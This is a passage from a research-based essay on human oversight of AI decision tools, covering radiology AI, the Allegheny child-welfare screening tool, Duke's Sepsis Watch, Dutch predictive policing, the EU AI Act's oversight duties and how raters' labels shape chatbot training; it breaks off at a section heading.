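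Three departments are too few to establish which of these conditions mattered most. The breast tool may simply have raised more false alarms. Nobody at Urbanside could tell, because the hospital lacked full information about what later happened to patients. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more images because of a spot the tool had not marked. A colleague examined the new images and judged the spot benign, so following the tool might have spared the patient a visit. But without knowing her health years later, one can't be certain the colleague and the tool were right.

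Lebovitz and colleagues argue that having a human in the loop is close to automation when professionals don't engage with a tool's results. This fits a doctor who accepts every result without thinking, but most of the breast and paediatric radiologists they describe kept their own opinion. Their diagnoses were about the same as they would have been without the tool, and took some extra time.

The problem has outlasted those products. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports on an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol describe the field as still caught between distrusting AI and depending on it too much. They propose giving radiologists and AI separate tasks instead of blending their work. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that makes AI for radiology, suggests that software might handle some categories of cases independently. No reviewer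 would then be there to disagree with the software, so someone would have to establish beforehand that it can handle those cases without review.

### From a phone call to a decision

Since August 2016, staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide which reports to investigate. Researchers have watched staff override the tool and analysed records of thousands of their decisions. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 call screeners and supervisors.

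A report starts with a call, perhaps from a teacher or a relative. The call screener asks what happened, looks up the family in public records and writes the report. She then runs the tool, which combines hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will end up in foster care within two years. If the report concerns several children, the tool shows their highest score. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. A score of 18 or more normally makes an investigation mandatory, though the supervisor can override this by giving a written reason. The caseworker who then visits the family does not see the score.

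By the time the score appears, the screener has usually formed an opinion. Some screeners used to bet informally on the score. The county deliberately told them little about how the tool worked, for fear that they would manipulate it, so betting was also a way to learn about it. Screeners also ran the tool with and without a particular family member to see how the score changed.

Screeners and supervisors told Kawakami and colleagues that they overrode the score mainly because of what the caller had alleged and the circumstances of the call. The tool counts past reports about a family but doesn't account for parents in a custody battle who keep reporting each other. In one case, the score seemed high because it included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Scores could also be too low. One family got a low score because the tool had no information about a visiting relative,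 but staff decided to investigate because of what the caller said about that relative.

Several workers wrongly thought that the tool always gave a higher score to a report with more people in it, but additional children lower the score. One screener said that the allegations made no difference, then watched the score rise after adding new ones. A supervisor once saw a score fall from 14 to 7 when the tool ran again with no apparent change to the data.

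The staff also wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the score concerned the next two years. A supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported only for missing school. The family's history might produce a high score, but the supervisor did not think that truancy put a teenager in danger.

Interviews like these can also explain why staff agree with a score. Some staff said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgement because managers monitored how often they overrode it. In the records, those decisions look the same as ones where the screener agreed with the score. One participant also mentioned holding back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly. This resembles the gaming that Christin found in courts, and it happened despite the county's secrecy about the tool.

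### Wrong scores and racial gaps

For the first year and a half, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. This gave researchers a set of real cases in which the system was known to be wrong, which is rare in fieldwork. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) analysed the county's records and, according to Kawakami and colleagues' summary, found that staff reliably detected and overrode mistaken recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff were checking the scores against information the tool did not have, and the later observations at the hotline support this.

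A "wrong" score in this study is one that the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a particular family, and that kind of error remained after the county fixed the fault. It may be harder to detect, because the score may not obviously conflict with the family's records.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same tool in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had investigated every report scoring 15 or more and no others, and compared this with what the staff decided.

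| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff using the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The staff's decisions differed from the hypothetical policy mostly for Black children. Staff sent about 2,400 fewer Black children and about 400 more white children for investigation than the tool would have, counting each child once per report. Supervisors also overrode 21% of the mandatory investigations.

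The staff look better in this comparison than they would by other standards. Allegheny County has never let the tool decide alone, and the gap was 11.3 points before the tool was introduced, only slightly larger than afterwards. The threshold of 15 also produces one of the largest gaps among those Cheng and colleagues tried, although staff had the smaller gap at every threshold. The researchers used corrected scores for the period of the technical fault, so in some cases the staff were responding to a different score from the one analysed. The exact percentages are provisional. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, takes its numbers from a separate extended analysis instead of the paper.

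The records don't show why the staff narrowed the gap. In the interviews, they said they considered the whole report and allowed for the tool's limitations. GroupLens quotes one screener who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant. If old convictions raise scores for Black families more often than for white families, ignoring those convictions would reduce the gap even if the screener never thought about race.

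That explanation is plausible, but the records end in 2018 and the interviews took place in 2021, when staff were using a newer version of the tool. At least six of the 13 participants had worked with the tool since its introduction and could have been describing long-standing habits, but the others could only describe what they did later.

### Local knowledge or inconsistency

In the Allegheny research, overriding looks like a valuable use of local knowledge. But people may also override a system inconsistently and bring back the prejudices it was supposed to limit. The county's human services department lists more consistent use of data by screeners among the tool's main aims, but also promises that screeners will always have discretion over how they use the score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Consistency and discretion are hard to combine because a screener who acts on something only she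 knows will sometimes treat similar families differently.

There is good evidence from the courts that professionals' overrides can worsen racial disparities. Pruss describes research from Kentucky, where a tool recommended which defendants to release before trial. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, but the total number of releases did not. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score from a tool used there. But their departures from the tool also spared young people the longer sentences they would have received if judges had followed it.

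It is therefore better to judge overrides case by case, starting with what evidence could support the screener's reason. A prison record can confirm that a father was in jail, and if the tool counted him as part of the household, the screener had good grounds to discount the score. A suspicion that parents are reporting each other out of spite is harder to confirm, and one of them may still be telling the truth.

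A professional's reason for overriding a system's advice may also rest on a mistake about the system. Suppose a screener discounts a high score because she thinks the family's five children have inflated it. The tool has already lowered the score to account for the number of children, so her correction introduces an error.

To test for inconsistency, a researcher could give the same reports and scores to several screeners who work separately. If some override the score and others don't, the decision depends partly on which screener takes the call. If they all agree, it might be because they share knowledge or because they share a prejudice. To find out which, the researcher would need a comparison like the one in Kentucky, between people of different groups whose cases are otherwise alike.

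Judging the supervisors' decisions by what later happens to the children can mislead, because an investigation is one way in which the county finds grounds to remove a child. Imagine 100 children with the same high score. Supervisors decide not to investigate 20 of them, and two of those 20 (10%) later enter foster care. The county investigates the other 80, and 24 of them (30%) enter foster care. The supervisors could have picked out the safer families, but the 20 might also have reached 30% if the county had investigated them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimates of accuracy have this problem. Later decisions in a case complicate the comparison further. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of a Wisconsin agency, maps several points at which algorithms enter a single case.

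An experiment can avoid much of this by showing the score for some reports and withholding it for others. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment with a similar tool in another county. A team of workers heard the full account of the call before one of them looked up the score, then discussed the report until they all agreed. The investigators who then handled the case had no access to the tool, so the score could not directly influence what they found. Such a comparison can show whether people decide better with the score than without it, but not which of their overrides were right.

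How much local knowledge can help also depends on how accurate the score is. *Better Together?* cites an internal figure of 0.72 for the Allegheny tool on a standard measure of ranking ability. This means that, given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, the tool gives the removed child the higher score about 72% of the time. It fails to do so in more than a quarter of such pairs, so a screener who knows something relevant about the family has many opportunities to improve on the score, though she has as many to make it worse.

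None of these tests will settle a disagreement about what the decision is for. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the staff did, but the staff were mostly trying to judge whether a child was in danger now. A worker who overrides the tool can therefore be right about the next two days even if they are wrong about the next two years. Nobody can count the errors until someone decides whether the hotline is meant to assess immediate danger or longer-term outcomes.

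### Advice from language models

The tools in these studies produced a score, a label or a mark on an image. A language model can explain its advice and answer questions about it, which is what the radiologists at Urbanside wanted. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that the evidence on how people misuse AI advice comes from relatively narrow tools, and that more general models might completely change the relationship between people and AI. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but he is right that the old results may not carry over.

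Lebovitz and colleagues argue that explanations would make it easier for professionals to engage with a tool but would not necessarily make them willing to, because reading an explanation takes time. A breast radiologist with less than three minutes per patient might dismiss a paragraph of explanation as quickly as a mark on the image.

In some areas, research on what professionals want from AI systems is further along than research on how they use them. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) is a participatory design study in which social service practitioners helped researchers explore possible uses of AI. This method can identify useful features before anyone builds them, but it can't show whether a caseworker will notice bad advice at the end of a long shift.

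Language models could also weaken the main advantage of the Allegheny screeners, who could correct the tool because they knew things about the family that were missing from its data. A screener who consults a language model would probably type in her own account of the call, and the model would base its advice on it. If she had misunderstood the caller, the advice would contain the same mistake, and its agreement with her would look like confirmation.

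## How deploying organisations shape the work of review

The breast radiologists at Urbanside had less than three minutes for each patient, and supervisors in Allegheny County had to give a written reason for stopping a mandatory investigation. The hospital and the county, not the software or the reviewers, had set these conditions before anyone looked at a case.

A deployer decides who reviews a system's outputs, how much time they have, what they are allowed to do about a mistake, and who answers for the errors that get through. It may make some of these decisions without noticing, for example by giving the job to whoever is on shift. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina considered them carefully when it introduced a warning system for sepsis, but its nurses still ended up doing work that nobody had planned.

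### From alert to doctor at Duke

Sepsis, an abnormal response to infection that can cause organ failure, is the leading cause of death among US hospital inpatients. Experts often disagree about whether a patient has it. Treatment is better defined, and US hospitals must report how often they complete a set of steps within three and six hours. Duke did poorly on this measure. Its clinicians thought staff usually recognised sepsis but failed to follow up.

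Duke had tried automatic warnings before Sepsis Watch. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that a pop-up appeared in the electronic records more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For Sepsis Watch, the team decided that a nurse would screen the alerts and phone the doctor. It chose the rapid response nurses, who care for patients all over the hospital and have to switch tasks quickly when something urgent comes up.

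Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how an alert was supposed to reach a doctor:

1. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis. A separate check runs every five minutes to find patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for it.
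2. Patients with a risk above 60% appear as red cards on the nurse's tablet. Those who meet the criteria appear as black cards.
3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for each of these patients.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse may not make the diagnosis.
5. If the doctor decides on treatment, the nurse tracks the steps on the tablet until they are complete, and leaves a note in the record for the doctor who takes over.

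According to Langer and colleagues, effective oversight requires both access to the facts and the power to change the outcome. Duke divided these between two people. The nurse could see the app but could not order treatment, which was up to an emergency doctor who did not see the app and learned of the alert only from the phone call.

Most of the red cards were also false alarms. At the 60% threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20%, so only about one in five patients flagged as high-risk would develop sepsis. The nurses' new job therefore included interrupting busy doctors about patients who mostly did not need the treatment.

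### The work nobody had designed

Repair work is the often unrecorded effort staff make to fit a system to the place where it is used. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins (2020) use the idea in *Repairing Innovation* to explain what happened at Duke. They argue that a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, such as who talks to whom and who may question whose judgement, and that someone has to repair these before the system can work as intended.

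At Duke, it was mostly nurses who relayed the sepsis system's warnings to emergency doctors, with whom they had previously had little contact. A nurse would call a doctor about a patient she might never have seen, because of a score she could not explain. Some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When they asked why the system had flagged someone, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro could not tell them: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The designers had put little effort into explanations, partly because the treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever its cause.

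The nurses began opening the patient's chart before they called the doctor, a step the design team had not included. This let them describe the patient's overall condition and prepare for the doctor's questions, and one interviewee called it "due diligence". Sendak and colleagues report that the nurses became experts at assessing sepsis remotely, although nurses normally assess patients in person. They also mention the emotional labour of the calls, which the written procedure described only as a phone conversation between two colleagues.

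Other repairs were more mundane. The nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, which presents a talk with Sarro and a manager from the project. They also made a standard paper form to use alongside the tablet. In January 2019, the developers released a second version of the app that added some of the missing functions, such as longer comments and a flag for treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given. The hospital also changed the calls. At first, the rapid response nurse asked a charge nurse to pass messages to the bedside nurse. Treatments were still being delayed, so she began to call the bedside nurse directly.

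Because a nurse read the chart first, the doctor heard a case put together from the records instead of a bare alert. This probably made false alarms easier to recognise, because the nurse could mention facts that did not fit. It could also have made a mistaken alert more persuasive, if the nurse had searched the chart for evidence to support it. The published studies do not measure how often either happened, but Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much early on and adjusted later.

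Another hospital could buy the model and test its accuracy on local patients without learning that nurses at Duke read the charts first. It might also underestimate the work involved. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time of the many students and trainees who contributed.

### Whether the alerts helped

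Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that Duke's hospital completed the required treatment steps for 28% of patients on average from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and for 63% over the next two quarters. There was no control group, and the model was only one of several changes. Nurses also began following up on unfinished treatments, staff received weekly reports on their performance, and a committee reviewed cases every month. If the clinicians were right that follow-up had been the main problem, much of the improvement could have come from the nurses' follow-up, and a cruder way of picking patients might have done nearly as well.

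Later accounts have made this evidence less clear. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* says the system improved treatment and cites a figure of 62.16% for timely antibiotics as support. That figure comes from Duke's records for March to August 2018, before the launch.

The team that built Sepsis Watch also wrote most of the detailed accounts of it. Elish had independent funding for her fieldwork, but she is a co-author of both papers by Sendak and colleagues. Her research for the project contributed to a total of 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, which was enough to discover the chart reading but not to count how many alerts nurses and doctors judged correctly. Duke extended the system to its two community hospitals in June 2019, and other researchers have since tested the model on records from Summa Health, a separate hospital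 group.

The hospital system described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) gave its nurses more authority. Nurses received the alerts and decided whether a doctor needed to know. They passed on about 55% of the alerts, which prevented many interruptions for emergency doctors, who might have 15 to 20 patients at a time. But if a nurse wrongly dismissed an alert, the doctor might never hear about it, whereas at Duke the doctor would still get a call. Deaths fell after the tool's introduction, and patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to get antibiotics promptly. However, the nurses presumably passed on alerts for the patients who looked most ill, and doctors might have treated many of them promptly anyway.

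### How many minutes a nurse had

Duke published enough about the nurses' caseload to estimate the time available for each patient. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. A nurse who did nothing else would therefore have:

60 minutes ÷ 4 alerts = 15 minutes per alert

In those 15 minutes she had to notice the card, read the chart, find out which doctor was responsible, reach them by phone, discuss the patient and record the result. She was also following earlier patients through six hours of treatment.

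An average shift was much quieter. About 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 more were at high risk, which makes 21 a day, or 10.5 in a 12-hour shift:

720 minutes ÷ 10.5 patients ≈ 69 minutes per patient

Both results overstate the time available for each patient, because the nurses also had other patients throughout the hospital. If those took up half of a nurse's time, she would have about 34 minutes per patient on an average shift and seven and a half in an hour with four alerts. The limit of four also covers only the red cards, and there were twice as many black ones. The average of 69 minutes doesn't reflect the times when a nurse has five cards on the screen and an emergency on another floor.

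The number of nurses also affected which patients the system flagged. Sendak and colleagues explain that the team set the alert threshold by considering the positive predictive value and the number of alerts. A lower threshold would catch more cases of sepsis early but would produce more calls than one nurse could make. With a second nurse, the hospital could have lowered the threshold. A patient with a 55% risk might therefore get no call because of a staffing decision, and the model's accuracy figures would not show this.

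Duke's governance committee watched for overload. Its weekly reports included the number of new patients at each hour of the day and the median time a patient stayed on the first list before the nurse moved the card. If that time had started to rise, the committee would have known the nurse was falling behind, even if she eventually made every call.

### Police staff who interpreted crime predictions

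The Duke nurses had to phone about every flagged patient, so they could add to an alert but not suppress it. Staff in the Dutch police had more freedom. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022), in *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, studied them for 31 months while the force introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crime incidents. The people who built the algorithm and the police managers who were meant to use it had little knowledge in common. The force assigned intelligence officers to translate between them.

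The intelligence officers began as messengers, who passed the algorithm's predictions on to managers. They later became interpreters, who explained what a prediction might mean, and then curators, who selected what the managers would see. Eventually they replaced the predictions with their own judgement.

The algorithm was opaque to the intelligence officers too, as the model at Duke was to the nurses. The officers gained this influence because managers wanted a reason for sending police to one neighbourhood rather than another, and the prediction came without one. An officer who supplied a plausible reason was the only person who seemed to know what the prediction meant, which explains the proverb in the study's title.

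Suppose the algorithm marks ten areas for the coming week. An intelligence officer thinks four of them make no sense and leaves them out. She explains the other six by referring to known offenders and recent burglaries, then adds a seventh that has been worrying her. The managers send out patrols, believing they are following the algorithm. This is the decoupling that Christin found in newsrooms and courts, but here the managers may not know about it. If burglaries fall, they may credit the algorithm's prediction, although they saw only the officer's revised list.

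The intelligence officers' choices may have been better than the algorithm's, because the officers knew their districts and the algorithm had only its data. But the managers could not easily tell, because they had no other forecast of next week's crime to compare with the officers' version. A doctor at Duke who doubted a nurse's account could examine the patient. To find out whether the officers were improving the predictions, the force would have had to keep both the original and edited lists and compare them with later crimes. Even that test would be imperfect, because patrols may prevent some crimes and uncover others.

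### Where deployers put the reviewer

Organisations differ widely in where they place human judgement. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in active use, and drew a diagram of each workflow with them. They sorted the systems by whether a person could affect the final output:

| Role of the person | Uses | Example |
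|---|---|---|
| None over the final output | 4 | Blurring images |
| Decides only when the system does not act alone | 4 | Insurance claims |
| Must approve the output | 5 | Loan applications |
| Uses the output in a larger piece of work | 7 | Reading chest X-rays |

In the insurance system, the insurer sets the confidence threshold and so determines which refusals a person will see. If a claim is simple and the system's confidence that it should be refused meets the threshold, the system refuses it without review. A claims analyst decides all other claims. However skilled the analysts are, they can't catch mistakes in the automatic refusals before they reach the customer, who can appeal.

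At the lender, the number of credit officers who must review an application depends on factors such as the size of the loan. That puts more people on the decisions that could cost the lender most, although a small loan may matter a great deal to the applicant. An extra officer helps only if each one examines the file rather than assuming that another has done so.

One of the four uses in the table's first row does include a professional. An AI system uses a video of people over 65 doing exercises to assess how they move. A physiotherapist checks the animated skeleton that the first model produces and can ask for a new recording if the quality is poor. A second model then writes the risk report, which goes to the user unchecked. The physiotherapist never judges the risk, though the deployer could truthfully say that a physiotherapist reviews the system's output.

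Jorgensen and colleagues recruited through personal and professional networks and could not verify what participants said. The 20 uses therefore show the range of arrangements but not how common each one is, and the study did not test whether any of them work. Most of the practitioners could not point to guidelines on good AI governance, though many could name laws or industry standards that applied to them. Some used systems from outside suppliers, which gave them less control over how the systems worked.

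*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) draws on diaries by two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot at a software company, and on interviews with eight AI experts. The chatbot's first prototype searched the company's manuals and used a language model to write answers, but these often differed from how support staff solved problems. The engineers rebuilt the chatbot around human-written procedures and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics, record questions it had failed to answer and look for gaps.

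The support staff therefore had to maintain the chatbot's knowledge as well as help customers, and its answers would become outdated if they had no time for this. Like the nurses at Duke, they knew how the work was really done, which the manuals did not record. Unlike at Duke, the company built their contribution into the software, so a manager could at least see it.

Authority over the chatbot was less settled. Suksakul and colleagues found that people negotiated who could decide what, based on their expertise and their confidence in the outputs, and often went beyond their formal roles. Human evaluation took a long time, so teams used it selectively, especially when automatic scores conflicted with what they saw in operation. This saves reviewers' time but misses errors that neither the scores nor the staff have picked up. The diaries are retrospective accounts by the people who designed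 the system. Other researchers checked them against project records, but it is easier to confirm from such records when a change happened than who had the final say.

### Who takes the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

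One case in Elish's paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core then melted. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor in turning the incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, the plant's procedures and the design of the control room. For Elish, the case shows how blame falls on the people nearest the controls, even when designers and managers have largely determined what those people can know.

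Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, gives a more recent example in *The Human Interface*, a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. After two Boeing aircraft crashed, people first blamed the pilots. It later emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

Sepsis Watch could produce a moral crumple zone without any malfunction. A nurse might call about a patient with a red card, and the doctor, who has six other patients waiting, might decide against treatment. If the patient then died of sepsis, the record would show that the system gave a warning, the nurse passed it on and the doctor dismissed it. It would leave out that about four in five such warnings were false alarms, which made the doctor's decision more reasonable than it looks afterwards.

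The Duke team took some responsibility for the system. Its members adopted the motto "we built it, we own it" and kept a 55-inch monitor in their office that showed the live app and the model's outputs. They also set up an outside board to monitor safety and discussed switching the system off if it brought no improvement. These measures made the team answerable for the tool's performance, but the doctor still made the final decision about each patient. Sendak and colleagues note that the law has traditionally held individual clinicians accountable for their decisions.

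In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Van Voorst analysed roundtable discussions with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers during a five-year EU-funded project. The study found that responsibility for algorithmic decisions was unevenly distributed and that oversight was worse when clinicians lacked digital literacy. Roundtables bring out worries that staff might not voice on a ward, but they record what people say about oversight rather than how they carry it out. A hospital that responds to the finding on digital literacy by giving doctors more training may add to their work and leave them just as exposed to blame.

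The term does not fit everyone blamed after an accident. A reviewer who had the relevant facts, enough time and the authority to act, but ignored an obvious error, has done the job badly. To tell the two situations apart, an investigator needs to know what the deployer had provided, what the caseload was that day, and what had happened to reviewers who raised objections before.

### What the EU AI Act requires

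The European Union's AI Act turns some of these decisions into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, the people who oversee it must be able to:

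- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

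Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The two articles contain some requirements on who reviews and with what authority, but much less on how much time reviewers get. Neither sets a maximum caseload, though one could argue that a reviewer with 30 seconds per case lacks the necessary support. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources when it puts the provider's oversight measures into practice, so an employer could appoint a well-trained reviewer with full authority to overrule the system and still give her more cases than she can read.

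These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from The National Law Review (July 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, recorded while a delay was still under discussion, Laux attributed it to missing technical standards, which are supposed to tell companies how to comply.

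### Whether people can do what the law asks

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and they often override it in ways that make decisions less accurate or less fair. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because the expectation that a person will catch errors makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and for the agency and the supplier to avoid responsibility for it.

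He would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that justification and reject it.

Field evidence on Green's first claim is mixed. The Kentucky judges who applied lenient recommendations unequally fit the claim well, but the Allegheny call screeners, who overrode scores that a technical fault had distorted, are evidence against it. The screeners had information that the tool lacked and a way to act on it. This suggests that the ability to oversee a system depends partly on the workplace, so a deployer can create it or take it away. But it doesn't justify a policy that merely requires a human reviewer, because such a policy also applies to workplaces where the reviewer has neither the information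 nor the time.

Laux largely accepts that overseers are unreliable. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold office. He also distinguishes oversight in which a decision cannot be made without a person from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards, because the two need different safeguards.

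On the podcast, Laux describes how a company might satisfy a checklist. It appoints an employee as overseer, gives her two sheets of paper explaining that errors and bias are bad, and records that she has been instructed. Someone would have to test her afterwards to know whether the instructions worked. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy this way before anyone relies on it, but concedes that this is slow and expensive and that businesses may not wait. He also points out that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective, which is close to Green's second objection.

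Green and Laux therefore disagree more about what should follow from reviewers' limits than about what reviewers can do. Green would keep a system out of use until the agency had shown that its oversight works. An agency could object that its current decisions are also poor, and that nobody had to prove unaided staff were reliable. In Thailand, the alternative to an imperfect eye-screening program was a wait of up to ten weeks for a specialist. A strict standard of proof could delay a tool that would have helped patients even with mediocre oversight.

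That objection is weaker where the system's main benefit is saving the deployer money. It also depends on a comparison with the old way of working, which the deployer would have to measure before switching the system on. Duke recorded how often patients got the right treatment in the months before Sepsis Watch. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires a deployer to do the same, or to test whether the people it has appointed can find the system's mistakes.

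## How raters, labellers and moderators shape a model's behaviour

People who rate and label data for AI developers may change how a model behaves towards everyone who uses it, though they seldom see the results of their judgements. A nurse at Duke, by contrast, could change one patient's treatment but not how Sepsis Watch scored the next patient. Content moderators, who decide which posts break a social media platform's rules, also influence models indirectly, because developers collect training text from the posts that remain.

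### From a judgement to a training signal

A rater's judgement typically reaches a model in six steps:

1. The developer, or a client of the firm that employs the rater, writes instructions that define the categories, such as what counts as a harmful answer.
2. The rater receives an item, which might be a photograph, a post or a chatbot's answer.
3. She judges it, usually by choosing from a fixed list of options.
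4. A reviewer or a program checks her work, often against other raters' judgements or a stored "correct" answer.
5. The developer combines several raters' judgements of the item into one label or score, which is called aggregation.
6. The result becomes a training signal, which makes some outputs of the model more likely and others less so.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking sleeping pills. The chatbot suggests reducing the dose over four weeks and seeing a doctor if problems occur. Three raters judge the answer. Under version 1 of their instructions, they should mark an answer "good" if it would help the user. Version 2 also requires the answer to be safe for anyone who might ask.

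| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Good | Good |
| Ben | Good | Bad |
| Chloe | Bad | Bad |
| Majority vote | Good | Bad |

Ana thinks the answer is useful and safe. Chloe thinks it is unhelpful because only a doctor should advise on this. Ben finds it useful but worries that four weeks is too fast for some people, so his vote depends on the instructions. The model learns to imitate the answer under version 1 of the instructions and to avoid it under version 2, although nobody's opinion has changed. In both cases one rater in three disagreed with the label, and the training data no longer shows this.

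Chatbot developers often ask raters to compare two answers instead. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers pool the comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. A common formula for the reward model is:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

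If two of three raters prefer answer A to answer B and the developer keeps all three votes, the best-fitting gap between the answers' rewards, r_A − r_B, is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the developer records only that A won, a bigger gap always fits better, and the record doesn't distinguish a 2–1 split from a unanimous vote. Keeping the votes helps the minority only a little, because A still has the higher reward and the chatbot still learns to prefer it.

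### Clients' categories

Fieldwork on these jobs began before chatbots were common. For *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who did small online tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Gray and Suri found that the workers helped one another find decent work and avoid bad clients, although the platforms treated them as separate individuals. Sarah Roberts's *Behind the Screen* (2019) draws on interviews with people who screen posts for social media companies, a job she named commercial content moderation. Many worked for contractors and had signed agreements not to talk about what they saw.

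Both books drew attention to a hidden workforce. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, looked more closely at where the labels come from. They spent several weeks in 2019 at two companies that label images, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews, some with managers and engineers elsewhere. At these companies, the personal views of annotators, the people who do the labelling, had little opportunity to affect the labels. Earlier research had mostly attributed biased labels to those views.

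One client of the Sofia company wanted data for face recognition on mobile phones. It instructed annotators to mark each face as male or female, place it in an age band, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". Nearly all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, which had no category. None of them asked Ali, the project manager, about it. He zoomed in on the eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" when the researcher told him she would struggle to tell whether someone was over 65.

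In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked a team to classify vehicles at a petrol station but gave them no categories. The team started with five categories and added more as they watched the video, unsure whether an SUV was a car or whether police cars needed their own category. Nati, the quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." A reviewer remembered being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

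Annotators at one company took their doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then the quality department and finally the client. The quality check therefore measured whether labels matched the client's wishes. Annotators could agree almost perfectly about a face's ethnicity even if the categories made no sense.

The Sofia annotators may have had more doubts than they expressed. Most spoke limited English, and the researchers interviewed them in English at their workplace. But the pattern extends beyond two companies. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answer they think the client wants because an honest one could cost them money.

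### Pay, time and secrecy

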